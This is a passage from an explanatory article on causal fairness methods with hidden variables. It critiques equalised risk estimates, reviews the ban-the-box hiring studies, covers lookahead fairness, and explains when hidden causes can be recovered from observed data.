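In Islam and colleagues' results, the fit to jail time became much worse, while gaps in inferred disadvantage changed only slightly, some widening and some narrowing. We would expect this if most of the adjustment was a worse fit, as in the last row of the table above. But the results do not establish that this happened, for several reasons.

Islam and colleagues do not report the regression coefficients. The effect of disadvantage on jail time might have grown even though the distribution of disadvantage hardly changed. The effect of the charge might also have changed, since the model can also account for a gap between groups through charge degree.

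Some of the loss of fit may come from the model's settings rather than the fairness constraint. Islam and colleagues chose the settings to suit the unconstrained model and reused them for the constrained one, which might have fit better with other settings at the same disparity in risk. The results might also change with a different random seed.

A better experiment would train both models from many seeds and report the results for a range of penalties. For each trained model, the researchers would divide the recorded gap in jail time into parts due to risk, disadvantage and charge, and an unexplained part. If disparity moves from risk to disadvantage, the part due to disadvantage should grow as the penalty increases for most seeds.

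The researchers would also need simulated data, where they know each person's true risk and disadvantage. Three versions would be useful:

- **The groups have equal risk.** The constraint should bring the estimates of both causes closer to the truth.
- **The groups have different risks.** The constraint should make the model overstate the part of the gap due to disadvantage, or fit worse.
- **Disadvantage has no effect on jail time, and the model's graph omits that arrow.** Jail time then no longer links the two causes. If inferred disadvantage still changed, the cause would have to be something else, such as chance in training.

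### Letting the recorded label absorb the gap

The jail-time model has no arrow from race or gender to jail time, so it has few ways to account for a gap once the analyst equalises risk. Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions*, include an arrow from group to the recorded outcome. In their model, each person has a hidden fair label, such as whether they would reoffend, and a recorded label, such as whether the police rearrested them. The recorded label depends on both the fair label and the group. They assume that the fair label is independent of the group, so any gap between groups in recorded labels counts as bias in the recording. They also assume that a person's other characteristics add no information about the recorded label once we know the fair label and the group. Without that assumption, the fair label could be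 unrelated to everything in the data.

With this design, requiring the fair labels to be equal across groups need not worsen the fit. Choi and colleagues prove that their model can always fit the data at least as well as one that makes the recorded label independent of group, and strictly better when the recorded labels differ between groups. This does not support the assumption that the fair labels are equal, because the other model allows no gap at all.

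They first tested the model on simulated data in which half of each group had a positive fair label. The chance of a positive recorded label was as follows:

| Fair label | Minority group | Majority group |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80% | 90% |
| Negative | 10% | 40% |

Overall, 45% of the minority and 65% of the majority received a positive recorded label. This 20-point gap came entirely from how the labels were recorded. The model predicted the fair labels well, with an average accuracy about 17 percentage points higher than that of a logistic regression with a fairness constraint.

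That success depended on where training began. When Choi and colleagues started from the assumption that the recorded labels were already fair, the estimated probabilities ended up close to the true ones. When they started from random values, some runs swapped the two fair labels in the majority group only, so a positive label had opposite meanings in the two groups. The fairness criterion still held, because half of each group had a positive fair label and the swap left the groups' rates equal. Fit is a poor guide to this problem, since the average log-likelihood on the smallest datasets was almost the same for both methods, at −7.022 with the informed start and −7.024 with random starts.

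Nobody knows the fair labels in real data, so Choi and colleagues measured accuracy against the recorded ones. The table compares their model with a version that has no hidden label. The gap is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities.

| Data | Accuracy, hidden label | Accuracy, no hidden label | Gap, hidden label | Gap, no hidden label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 88.1% | 87.7% | 0.009 | 0.024 |
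| Adult (income) | 82.2% | 83.1% | 0.028 | 0.084 |
| German (credit) | 64.7% | 68.0% | 0.056 | 0.050 |

The German dataset covers only 1,000 people, and Choi and colleagues consider its results too noisy to interpret. In the other two datasets, the hidden label reduced the gap by more than half with little change in accuracy.

The model also estimates how biased the recorded labels are. In the Adult data, it inferred that about 60% of women with a positive fair label had a negative recorded one. A woman whom the census recorded as having a low income really did have one, so the fair label can only describe the income she would have had in a fairer world. The 60% figure is not a measurement of discrimination, because it depends on assuming that equal shares of women and men would have had high incomes in that world.

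### What can a user conclude from equal estimates?

An equalised risk estimate expresses an assumption about groups and is not evidence for it. A judge who saw similar average scores for Black and white defendants could not infer that the two groups are equally likely to offend, because the analyst required the scores to be similar. Likewise, if inferred disadvantage becomes more unequal after the analyst equalises risk, the increase results from the constraint and the structure of the model, not new evidence of disadvantage.

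Islam and colleagues' constrained estimates are harder to interpret because they are only partly equal. They are a compromise between the estimates that best fit the data and those that would follow from assuming equal risk, and the size of the penalty determines how close they are to each.

The assumption of equal risk may still be correct, but it has to be justified on other grounds. Many models make a similar assumption. For example, *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), which proposes a method for learning fair decisions from biased labels, assumes that the true label is independent of group membership. When one group does worse on a test question, researchers who study educational tests likewise have to decide whether the question is biased or the groups differ in the ability it tests. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) argues that telling these explanations apart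 takes causal reasoning and knowledge of the subject.

In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) tested cases where the assumption is wrong, using simulated data in which the groups' true labels differed and the recorded labels were also biased. Methods that enforced equal results removed the real difference along with the bias. Their method, which lets users specify how often bias changes a label, removed only the bias. It worked best when users supplied the correct rate, though small errors did little harm. The method cannot safely learn that rate together with the classifier, because different combinations of the two fit the data equally well. Users therefore have to get the rate from outside knowledge or from a small sample with known true labels.

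Adriaensen and colleagues also had a true and a biased label for each of 856 real students. The true label was whether the student had passed an exam, and the biased label was a guess by people whom other researchers had primed to underrate male students. Methods that enforced equal results seemed to predict better than the team's own when judged against the guesses, but they did worse when judged against the exam results, which have no equivalent for risk of crime.

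## Can blocking a pathway backfire because people respond?

In the jail-time example, a law that forbade judges to consider criminal records cut the gap in average jail time from 1.68 months to 1.20. That result depends on judges not replacing the record with something else. Suppose they still know each defendant's group. Instead of adding four months for a record, they add four months multiplied by the chance they think a member of that group has one. The gap becomes

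gap = 1.20 + 4(b_B − b_A)

where b_A and b_B are the judges' guesses for the two groups. The true shares are 28% in group A and 40% in group B, so accurate guesses bring the gap back to 1.68 months. If judges guess 20% for group A and 60% for group B, the gap grows to 2.80 months. Even accurate guesses harm some people, because members of group B without a record serve an extra 1.6 months for records they don't have.

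### How employers fill in a missing answer

The best-studied real case comes from hiring. Many US job application forms ask whether the applicant has a criminal conviction, often with a box to tick. "Ban the box" laws remove the question from the form and postpone any background check. New Jersey allows a check after the first interview, and New York City only after a conditional job offer. Supporters hoped the laws would help people with records get interviews and narrow the racial gap in employment. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016) cites an estimate that 25% of Black people in the US have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else.

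The pathway that these laws try to block is

race → criminal record → employer's belief about the record → callback

When the form asks the question, the employer's belief comes from the answer, and race affects the belief only through the record. Removing the question deletes the arrow from the record to the belief. But the employer may still want to know, and may guess from the applicant's race. The graph then gains an arrow that it did not have before:

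race → employer's belief about the record → callback

Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means treating a person based on a generalisation about their group because information about the individual is missing or hard to get. US law forbids it in hiring even when the generalisation is accurate, though the ban is hard to enforce. Employers are still tempted to guess before the later background check, because interviewing someone and then rejecting them wastes their time.

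Accurate guesses can also widen a gap if employers use a cut-off. An employer might call back anyone with less than a 20% chance of having a conviction. With the conviction question on the form, and the shares above, the employer calls back 75% of Black applicants and 94% of white ones. Without the question, the employer estimates a 25% chance of a conviction for every Black applicant and a 6% chance for every white one, so it calls back all the white applicants and none of the Black ones.

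In the earlier cases, behaviour was fixed, so an intervention changed one variable or one equation and left the rest of the graph alone. Here the employer's equation changes in response to the law, so an arrow appears or grows stronger. An analyst can't estimate the strength of the new arrow from past hiring records at employers that asked the question, because those employers had no need to guess. The analyst could add the question itself to the graph, with one rule for the employer's belief when the form includes it and another when it does not. The law would then change only one variable, but the analyst would still need evidence about how employers guess.

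### The callback experiment

Agan and Starr (2018) collected such evidence in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each law took effect in 2015. The applications were for entry-level jobs, mostly at retail and restaurant chains. Each pair of applications went to the same store, one from a Black applicant and one from a white applicant, with names that implied their race. The researchers randomly varied whether each applicant had a felony conviction, whether he had a one-year gap in employment, and whether he had a high-school diploma or a GED (an equivalency certificate).

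Many companies had never asked about convictions, so the laws did not affect their forms. This allowed a "triple-differences" comparison:

1. Calculate the difference between white and Black callback rates.
2. Calculate how much that difference changed after the law.
3. Subtract the change over the same period at companies that had never asked.

The third step controls for any general shift in how employers treated Black and white applicants. In the 2016 working paper, the laws widened the gap by about four percentage points, and the effect was similar in both places.

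At companies that removed the question about criminal records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than Black applicants before the ban-the-box laws and 43% more afterwards. The working paper put the second figure at 45%. *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by the field-experiment research network J-PAL, reports that the gap rose from 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, to 4.4. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Do ban-the-box policies increase racial discrimination in hiring?* wrongly reported that Black applicants received 45% fewer callbacks. If white applicants received 45% more, Black applicants received 31% fewer.

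Agan's slides, which the Minneapolis Fed (2018) published, give the callback rates behind the averages:

| Applicants | Before, with a conviction | Before, without one | After the question was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.0% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| White | 8.7% | 14.1% | 14.8% |

White applicants with convictions gained the most, about six points. Black applicants with convictions gained about two points, while Black applicants without convictions, who could no longer show a clean record, lost about three.

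The table also gives a rough idea of what employers assumed. If callbacks fall in proportion to the suspected chance of a conviction, a callback rate of 10.3% for Black applicants implies that employers suspected a 57% chance that each had a conviction. They treated white applicants as if none had one. In the population, an estimated 25% of Black people and 6% of white people have a conviction. Those estimates cover all ages and both sexes, so they may not fit young men applying for low-wage jobs, and the calculation ignores other changes over time. But the result is consistent with Agan and Starr's conclusion that employers exaggerate the racial difference in convictions.

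Another result suggests that employers were not guessing carefully. J-PAL notes that having a GED instead of a diploma predicts a criminal record much better than race does, yet it made no difference to callbacks. Employers who only wanted to avoid people with records would have considered which credential an applicant had.

The sixfold increase in the gap overstates the effect on real applicants, however. By design, equal shares of the fictitious Black and white applicants had convictions, so the gap before the laws left out the disadvantage that Black applicants face because more of them have records. Weighting the callback rates by the population estimates gives a different picture:

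| | Black applicants | White applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12.1% | 13.8% | 1.7 points |
| After | 10.3% | 14.8% | 4.5 points |

The gap still widens, but to about two and a half times its original size instead of nearly six times. On these figures, removing the question would increase callbacks for Black applicants as a whole only if more than 57% of them had convictions.

### Did employment fall?

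A drop in callbacks for Black applicants might not reduce their employment, because employers might hire a larger share of those they interview, or applicants might find work with employers that behave differently. Doleac and Hansen (2018) therefore looked at employment in *The Unintended Consequences of “Ban the Box”*. They used data from 2004 to 2014 from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of US households. Places adopted the laws at different times, so they could compare changes in employment in places that had just adopted one with changes elsewhere.

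The study focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the group most likely to have recently left prison. After a law took effect, Black men in this group were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job, a fall of 5.1%. For Hispanic men the fall was 2.3 points, with weaker statistical support.

Several details fit the idea that employers were guessing. The effects were larger for men who had not finished high school, who are more likely to have been in prison recently. They were smaller where Black or Hispanic people made up more of the population, perhaps because employers there could not turn away so many applicants. They were also larger when unemployment was high and employers had more people to choose from. Older Black men without degrees became more likely to have a job, which is hard to explain if employers simply disliked Black workers.

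Doleac called for states to repeal the laws. In *Racial Profiling in Hiring*, Emsellem and Avery (2016) replied for the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group that supports the laws. They called repeal the wrong conclusion and argued for stronger action against racial discrimination instead. The law professor Noah Zatz likewise argued, in a series ending with *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences Part III*, that the blame belongs to employers who stereotype. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it does not refute the causal claim, because a law can widen a gap by prompting employers to act illegally. The objection does matter for policy, since effective enforcement against discrimination would block the arrow from race to the employer's belief and leave the rest of the policy in place. Agan and Starr considered pairing the laws with better enforcement or with tax credits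 for hiring people with records.

Other critics, in a letter published by NELP (2019), weighted Doleac and Hansen's estimates for different groups of Black men by the size of each group. They found a slight increase in employment for Black men aged 25 to 64. So the original finding, even if correct, concerns young men without degrees and does not show that the laws reduced employment among Black men in general.

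Two re-analyses raise doubts about the finding for young men too. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the CPS analysis to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers:

| Period | Estimated change in employment, Black men aged 25 to 34 without a degree |
|---|---|
| 2004–2014 | Down 3 to 4 points |
| 2014–2019 | Up 2 to 3 points |
| 2004–2019 | Down 2 points |

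Only the first estimate was even marginally significant. A tighter labour market after 2014 might explain the reversal, but Kaestner and Wang suspect that the early fall in employment was due to chance. Most of it came from laws that covered only state government jobs. These laws seemed to reduce employment by about 10 points, although only about 2% of the men had such jobs. Their effect was also close to zero in places with many state jobs, where it should have been largest.

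*Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) corrected errors in the record of which places had which laws. The CPS estimate hardly changed, but the estimate from the American Community Survey, which covers far more people and so should make an effect of that size easier to detect, was no longer statistically significant. The difference between the two estimates was statistically significant, and differences in the mix of people surveyed or in how the surveys weight them didn't seem to explain it.

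The evidence that removing the question widened the racial gap in callbacks is fairly strong for young men applying to low-wage chains in New Jersey and New York City. The experimenters controlled everything on the applications and compared companies that removed the question with companies that had never asked it. But this was one experiment, and the size of the effect may differ in other jobs or places. The evidence that the laws reduced employment among young Black men is weak, because the result changes with the survey and period used. That does not prove the laws were harmless. Kaestner and Wang warn that all the national studies, including their own, have trouble detecting small effects.

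The two results can both be right. Most of the laws in force before 2014 covered only public employers, while the callback experiment tested private ones. Some employers also don't comply. Kaestner and Wang cite a survey in which 21% of businesses in the Minneapolis–St Paul area still had the question on their forms in 2016, despite the law. Employers who ignore the law or quietly check records early have no reason to guess who has a record.

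It is unclear whether the laws help people with criminal records find work. Kaestner and Wang's review reports that their employment fell after a Massachusetts law, though trends there may have differed beforehand. It also reports no meaningful effect in Seattle, which Rose (2021) studied, and a rise of about four points in the chance that young adults with convictions held a public-sector job. Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, found that people with records were no more likely to get through the final background check after two such policies took effect. They suggest that employers may have relied more on other hiring criteria that correlate with a criminal record.

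Studies of other information employers use suggest the same mechanism. Doleac and Hansen describe research in which drug testing by employers raised Black employment by 7% to 30%, apparently because it let applicants who did not use drugs prove it. EconoFact, a site that summarises economic research, reports that banning checks of applicants' credit histories reduced job-finding among Black applicants by 7% to 16%. By contrast, personality tests at one national firm did not change the racial mix of its hires, even though minority applicants tend to score lower. Hiding information harms a group on average when employers assume something worse than the truth, and helps it when they assume something better.

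### When people respond to a prediction

The people a model assesses can also respond. A borrower may work on their finances to earn a better credit score, or a student may study harder to earn a place. In *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness*, Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2024) study a person's status after such a response, such as their ability to repay a loan. Lookahead counterfactual fairness requires this later status to be the same whatever the person's group, whereas counterfactual fairness applies that requirement to the prediction.

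Their simplest model has two hidden causes, U₁ and U₂, and a group variable G that equals −1 or 1. A person's status is

Y = U₁ + U₂ + G

A predictor equal to U₁ + U₂ is counterfactually fair, because group does not affect either hidden cause. People then change their hidden causes in whichever direction raises their prediction, and change them more when the prediction responds more steeply:

U′ = U + η × (rise in the prediction per unit of U)

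The number η measures how much effort people can make. With η = 1, this predictor leads everyone to raise each hidden cause by 1, so everyone's status rises by 2. The gap between a person's status and the status they would have in the other group stays the same, because the response doesn't change the direct effect of group on status.

Zuo and colleagues close the gap by giving people different incentives. Write Y* for the status a person would have had in the other group. In this example, a predictor equal to Y*²/4 raises each person's status by exactly Y*. Their later status is then Y + Y*, which is the same whichever group they belong to. For someone with U₁ + U₂ = 1.5, the results are:

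| | Status now | Later, fair predictor | Later, lookahead predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the disadvantaged group | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| In the other group | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Gap | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The lookahead predictor treats the two groups unequally now. It gives this person a score of 1.56 if they belong to the disadvantaged group and 0.06 if they belong to the other, so it violates ordinary counterfactual fairness. It also requires the designer to know the structural equations and how strongly people will respond.

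Zuo and colleagues state a general theorem that no counterfactually fair predictor can make later status equal if group affects present status and people's responses depend only on their hidden causes and the prediction. The theorem is too broad as stated. If status were G × U, for instance, a response that reduced U to zero would close the gap. The theorem holds when group adds a fixed amount to status, as in the example.

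They also tested the idea on the law-school data that Kusner and colleagues had used, simulating students who responded to a prediction by increasing their hidden knowledge. The counterfactually fair predictor left an average gap of 0.026 in later grades, on a scale from −4 to 4. The lookahead predictor eliminated the gap but raised the mean squared error from 0.496 to 0.529. A weaker version halved the gap with an error of 0.493. The test didn't observe how real students respond, and the counterfactually fair predictor left the gap in place because the simulation's equations make extra knowledge raise everyone's grades by the same amount.

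A counterfactually fair predictor did not widen the later gap in any of these experiments. It left the gap unchanged or, in two simulations with non-linear equations, narrowed it by 14% and 36%. As evidence of widening, Zuo and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of lending by Lydia Liu and others, who argue that a loan can harm a borrower who cannot repay it. That analysis concerned different fairness criteria, such as equal approval rates.

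Suppose a bank equalises its approval rates by making extra loans to a disadvantaged group. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. If 40% of the extra borrowers repay, their scores fall by an average of 40 points, and the gap in credit scores between the groups widens. If 80% repay, their scores rise by an average of 20 points and the gap narrows. Their average score stays the same if two-thirds repay, so to predict which way the gap will move, the bank needs to know how likely the extra borrowers are to repay.

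## Can hidden causes be recovered from observed data?

Suppose courts detain 30% of group A and 42% of group B before trial. In this invented example, everyone has at least a 10% chance of detention, a high risk of crime adds 40 percentage points, and heavy disadvantage adds another 40. Both causes are hidden. At least three models fit the two detention rates exactly:

| | High risk, A and B | Heavy disadvantage, A and B | Part of gap from risk | Part of gap from disadvantage |
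|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% and 50% | 30% and 30% | 12 points | 0 |
| Model 2 | 20% and 20% | 30% and 60% | 0 | 12 points |
| Model 3 | 20% and 35% | 30% and 45% | 6 points | 6 points |

A programme that gave both groups the same risk would close the gap under model 1, leave it unchanged under model 2 and halve it under model 3. If courts record only group membership and detention, researchers cannot tell which model is right, however many defendants they study.

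The observed data identify the 12-point total gap but not how it splits into its two parts. Sood and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, describe this kind of failure as two causal models that satisfy the same assumptions and produce the same observed distribution but give different answers to the causal question. Identifiability therefore depends on which question is asked.

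### Three indicators of one cause

Recovery becomes possible when a hidden cause affects several recorded variables, called indicators. Take one continuous hidden cause F and three indicators:

X₁ = λ₁F + e₁, X₂ = λ₂F + e₂, X₃ = λ₃F + e₃

Each λ, called a loading, is the strength of one arrow. Put F and the indicators on a scale where each has a variance of 1, and assume that the errors are independent of F and of one another. The correlation between any two indicators is then the product of their loadings, so r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂, and likewise for the other pairs. Three correlations are enough to find three loadings:

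λ₁² = r₁₂ r₁₃ / r₂₃

If the correlations are r₁₂ = 0.48, r₁₃ = 0.40 and r₂₃ = 0.30, then λ₁² = 0.64 and the loadings are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Reversing the signs of F and all three loadings leaves the fit unchanged, so the analyst has to decide which end of the scale means "more". With only two indicators, the data determine the product λ₁λ₂ but not the individual loadings.

After accounting for race and sex, the law-school model of Kusner and colleagues links a student's earlier grades, exam score and first-year average only through the student's unobserved knowledge.

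The formula gives poor estimates when indicators are weak. If the loadings are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, r₂₃ is only 0.01. In a sample of 1,000 people, chance could easily raise it to 0.04, and the estimate of λ₁² would drop from 0.64 to 0.16. The formula also gives a wrong answer, without warning, if two indicators share another cause. A fourth indicator provides a check, because a single hidden cause implies that r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ are all equal.

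Even when the loadings are known, each person's value of F can only be estimated. With loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 and normally distributed errors, the three indicators together account for 73% of the variation in F. Adding more people to the sample does not recover the other 27%.

### Hidden causes with a few levels

A similar rule applies when the hidden cause sorts people into classes, such as low and high disadvantage. Suppose two yes-or-no indicators are each present in 50% of a population, and 34% of people have both. One explanation is that 50% of people are disadvantaged, and that each indicator is present in 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. Another is that 36% are disadvantaged, with rates of 90% and 27.5% in the same two groups. Both explanations produce the same observed figures. A third indicator with the same rates would distinguish them, because 26.0% of people would have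 all three indicators under the first explanation and 27.6% under the second.

The mathematician Joseph Kruskal found a general condition for three indicators in the 1970s. For each indicator, write down the probabilities of its values in every class, one row per class. The indicator's Kruskal rank, I, is the largest number such that any I of these rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. With r classes, the data determine all the probabilities if

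I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

and the indicators are independent of one another within each class. For two classes, an indicator has rank 2 if its distribution differs between the classes and rank 1 if it does not. All three indicators must therefore differ between the classes, so that 2 + 2 + 2 reaches the required 6.

*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) extended the result to more indicators by combining them into three groups. Three yes-or-no indicators are enough for two classes, five for three or four classes, and seven for five to eight. The number of classes must be known in advance.

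These results have two qualifications. The first is label swapping. As in the jail-time model, the names of the classes can be exchanged, and r classes can be named in r! ways. The second is that identifiability is only "generic", meaning that it can fail for a set of exceptional parameter values with measure zero. Allman and colleagues argue that an analyst is unlikely to meet these exceptions. But some exceptions describe plausible situations, such as a supposed indicator that the hidden cause does not affect, and parameter values close to an exception require very large samples.

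A model's parameters can't always be recovered, even when the data supply more independent numbers than there are unknown parameters. The statistician Leo Goodman described a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no indicators, which has 14 unknown parameters, while the data supply 15 independent numbers. The distributions that the model can produce vary in only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many sets of parameters fit the same data. Goodman also gave a general test for identifiability in 1974, but according to *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* (2021), it establishes only local identifiability. This rules out other solutions close to the one the analyst has found, but not solutions further away.

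If the conditions hold, an analyst can use the recovered classes to correct for confounding. Sood and Shah give the example of insulin and blood sugar. Higher doses go with higher blood sugar in the pooled data, because the type of diabetes affects both the dose and the response. Within each type, higher doses go with lower blood sugar. If the records omit the type but the analyst can recover its distribution, the distribution of outcomes after setting the dose to a is

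P(y | do(a)) = Σ_u P(u) P(y | a, u)

where u is the type of diabetes. Dose and blood sugar alone would not be enough to recover it. They are only two indicators, and one affects the other.

### Several continuous causes

A further ambiguity, called rotation, arises with two or more continuous hidden causes. Suppose risk of crime Z and disadvantage U are independent within each group and normally distributed with a variance of 1, and that jail time is

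T = 3Z + 4U + e

Now define two new causes, Z′ = 0.6Z + 0.8U and U′ = −0.8Z + 0.6U. They are also independent within each group, normally distributed and have a variance of 1. In terms of these causes,

T = 5Z′ + e

If Z and U affect other recorded variables, the analyst can rewrite the equations for those variables in the same way. The rotated model then fits all the data exactly as well as the original but explains the gap differently. Suppose group B's average is one unit higher on U and the same on Z. The entire four-month gap comes from U in the original model, whereas in the rotated model group B's average is 0.8 higher on Z′ and the entire gap comes from Z′.

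Restrictions on the arrows can remove this freedom. If the analyst knows that risk affects a certain indicator and disadvantage does not, they can rule out most rotations. In linear models, they can also tell independent causes apart if the causes are not normally distributed.

Non-linear models allow hidden causes to be mixed in many more ways than rotation. Machine learning researchers use the term disentanglement for learning a set of numbers that each correspond to one underlying cause. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general without labels or further assumptions. If the causes are independent and continuous, every cause can be mixed with every other in infinitely many ways without changing the distribution of the recorded data. A better fit or a larger neural network therefore cannot establish that a model has found the real causes.

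### Auxiliary variables, proxies and priors

One remedy is to use an auxiliary variable, a recorded variable that changes the distribution of the hidden causes. Islam and colleagues cite two such methods, both of which assume that the hidden causes are independent once the auxiliary variable is known. In the rotation example, suppose the auxiliary variable is the period in which the data were collected, and the standard deviation of risk is 1 in the first period and 2 in the second. The original causes are independent in both periods, but the rotated ones are independent only in the first and have a covariance of −1.44 in the second. An analyst who assumes independence within each period can therefore reject the rotated model. This works only if the causes affect jail time in the same way in both periods.

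Race could in principle serve as the auxiliary variable in a model of jail time, but only if it shifted the hidden causes without affecting the indicators in any other way. For risk of crime, the fairness constraint of Islam and colleagues tries to remove that same shift.

A proxy is an imperfect measurement of the hidden cause itself. If the analyst knows how often it is wrong, one proxy is enough to recover how common the cause is:

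true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a survey question flags 44% of a group as disadvantaged. If it flags 80% of people who are disadvantaged and 20% of those who are not, the true share is (0.44 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 40%. If it flags only 70% of disadvantaged people and still flags 20% of the others, the true share is 48%. The error rates have to come from a sample in which researchers know the true values, as in the experiments by Adriaensen and colleagues, or from additional proxies that satisfy the three-indicator rule.

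A prior distribution can also single out one answer, but when the data cannot settle a question, the answer depends on the prior no matter how much data is collected. In the example of the 12-point gap in detention, one analyst initially expects 2 points to come from risk and 6 from disadvantage, with a standard deviation of 2 points on each. After learning that the total is 12, the analyst revises these estimates to 4 and 8. A second analyst, who starts with the opposite expectations, ends with 8 and 4. Both analysts' revised estimates have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and data on a million more defendants would not reduce it or bring the two analysts closer together.

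### Does the jail-time model meet the conditions?

In the jail-time graph of Islam and colleagues, systemic disadvantage has arrows to three recorded variables: age, charge degree and jail time. But charge degree also has an arrow to jail time, so the three are not independent given disadvantage. For Kruskal's condition, charge degree and jail time must therefore count as one combined indicator, which leaves too few indicators, only two. Dividing age or jail time into finer categories would not help.

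A linear version of the graph shows how much this matters. Suppose all the variables have a variance of 1 and the correlations are 0.20 between age and charge, 0.24 between age and jail time, and 0.30 between charge and jail time. (A minus sign on age would not change the argument.) These two models both reproduce all three correlations:

| Arrow | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantage → age | 0.40 | 0.80 |
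| Disadvantage → charge | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Disadvantage → jail time | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Charge → jail time | 0 | 0.24 |

The total effect of disadvantage on jail time, including the pathway through the charge, is 0.60 in model 1 and 0.30 in model 2. An analyst who used the wrong model could misestimate the benefit of reducing disadvantage by a factor of two.

Risk of crime has even fewer indicators. The criminal record and COMPAS score are inputs to it, and jail time is the only recorded variable it affects. Suppose people with a long record average 20 days in jail and people with a clean record average 10. It might be that everyone with a long record is high risk, nobody with a clean record is, and high risk adds 10 days to a baseline of 10. Or 75% of people with a long record and 25% of people with a clean one might be high risk, with high risk adding 20 days to a baseline of 5. Either case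 would produce the same two averages.

In this model, only the shape of the distribution can distinguish between such explanations. The model assumes that jail time follows a bell curve around the value that the regression predicts, and a mixture of equally wide bell curves can be separated in only one way. The separation depends on that assumption, but jail stays tend to be skewed, with many short ones and a few very long ones. The model may fit this skew with its levels of "risk", even if those levels have little to do with anyone's likelihood of offending.

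Islam and colleagues recognise that models of this general type are not identifiable. They wanted a method that needs no labels, so they used informed priors on the coefficients instead of an auxiliary variable, and they describe the resulting hidden variables as "identifiable and meaningful". They do not prove this for the jail-time model or report the priors they used in it. The additive regression, the bell-shaped errors and the priors may together determine a single answer, but that answer would then depend on those assumptions.

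One known prior makes the two levels of disadvantage equally likely before the model uses any data on a person, so the model does not estimate how common heavy disadvantage is. This probably helps explain why the model divided each racial group almost evenly between the two levels. In the example with two indicators, a population in which 36% of people are disadvantaged produces the same data as one in which 50% are, so a model that fixes the share at 50% would fit the data perfectly even if the true share were 36%.

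Distinguishing the two hidden causes also depends on which arrows are missing. In the graph, only risk connects the criminal record to jail time, and only disadvantage affects age. If heavy policing gives disadvantaged people longer records, the estimate of risk will include some of the effect of disadvantage. A measure of offending that did not come from the police would help, but arrest records are a doubtful substitute.

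### A hidden attribute designed to be identifiable

Recent work has tried to build identifiability into a fairness method. In *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026) alter a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. In one of their examples, a university awards scholarships to students who are likely to succeed. It regards test scores as off limits because wealthier families can pay for preparation and repeated attempts. But a low-income student's high score may reflect resilience, an unrecorded trait that predicts success, and ignoring test scores would discard that information.

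Their method, LatentPre, adds a hidden attribute to stand for such missing factors:

1. It removes all arrows to the outcome from race, sex and the off-limits attributes.
2. It adds a hidden attribute that is independent of race and sex, with arrows to the outcome and to the off-limits attributes that used to affect the outcome directly.
3. It divides those off-limits attributes into two sets and removes any arrows between them. The two sets and the outcome then serve as three indicators.
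4. It estimates the probabilities in this graph, generates new training data from them and deletes the hidden column.

Zheng and colleagues use Kruskal's result to prove that the model is generically identifiable, up to label swapping. The proof requires at least two of the three indicators to each have at least as many possible values as there are hidden states.

Researchers tested the method on income records (Adult), the Broward County records (COMPAS) and a larger set of census records. In one test, they moved useful attributes into the off-limits set, as a cautious analyst might. In the other, they deleted them. They measured discrimination by comparing the odds of a positive prediction between groups whose permitted attributes were the same. They measured predictive performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

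| Data | Discrimination, attributes off limits | AUC, attributes off limits | Discrimination, attributes deleted | AUC, attributes deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −80% | −0.2% | −75% | −0.4% |
| COMPAS | −46% | −0.5% | −50% | −0.3% |
| Census | −77% | −4.2% | −83% | −2.6% |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the fall in discrimination to the removal of unfair arrows, and use the hidden attribute to preserve predictive performance. On the Adult data, allowing up to six hidden states instead of one (equivalent to having no hidden attribute) raised AUC by 14.7% when the useful attribute was prohibited and by 3.7% when it was missing.

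This is good evidence that the hidden attribute carries useful information, but it does not establish that the attribute measures resilience or any other particular trait. The proof of identifiability applies to the simplified graph, where deleting the arrows between two sets of attributes makes them independent. In reality, the sets may still affect each other or share another cause, and the hidden attribute could then partly reflect that connection. Zheng and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing the division that leaves the least dependence between the sets, but this may not eliminate it.

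They also tested the method on 50,000 simulated records from a known graph. After they deleted two attributes, the hidden attribute restored links between the outcome and the attributes that the deleted ones had affected. They compared graphs, so the test did not measure how accurately the method inferred each record's missing values.

### How much does the choice of estimator matter?

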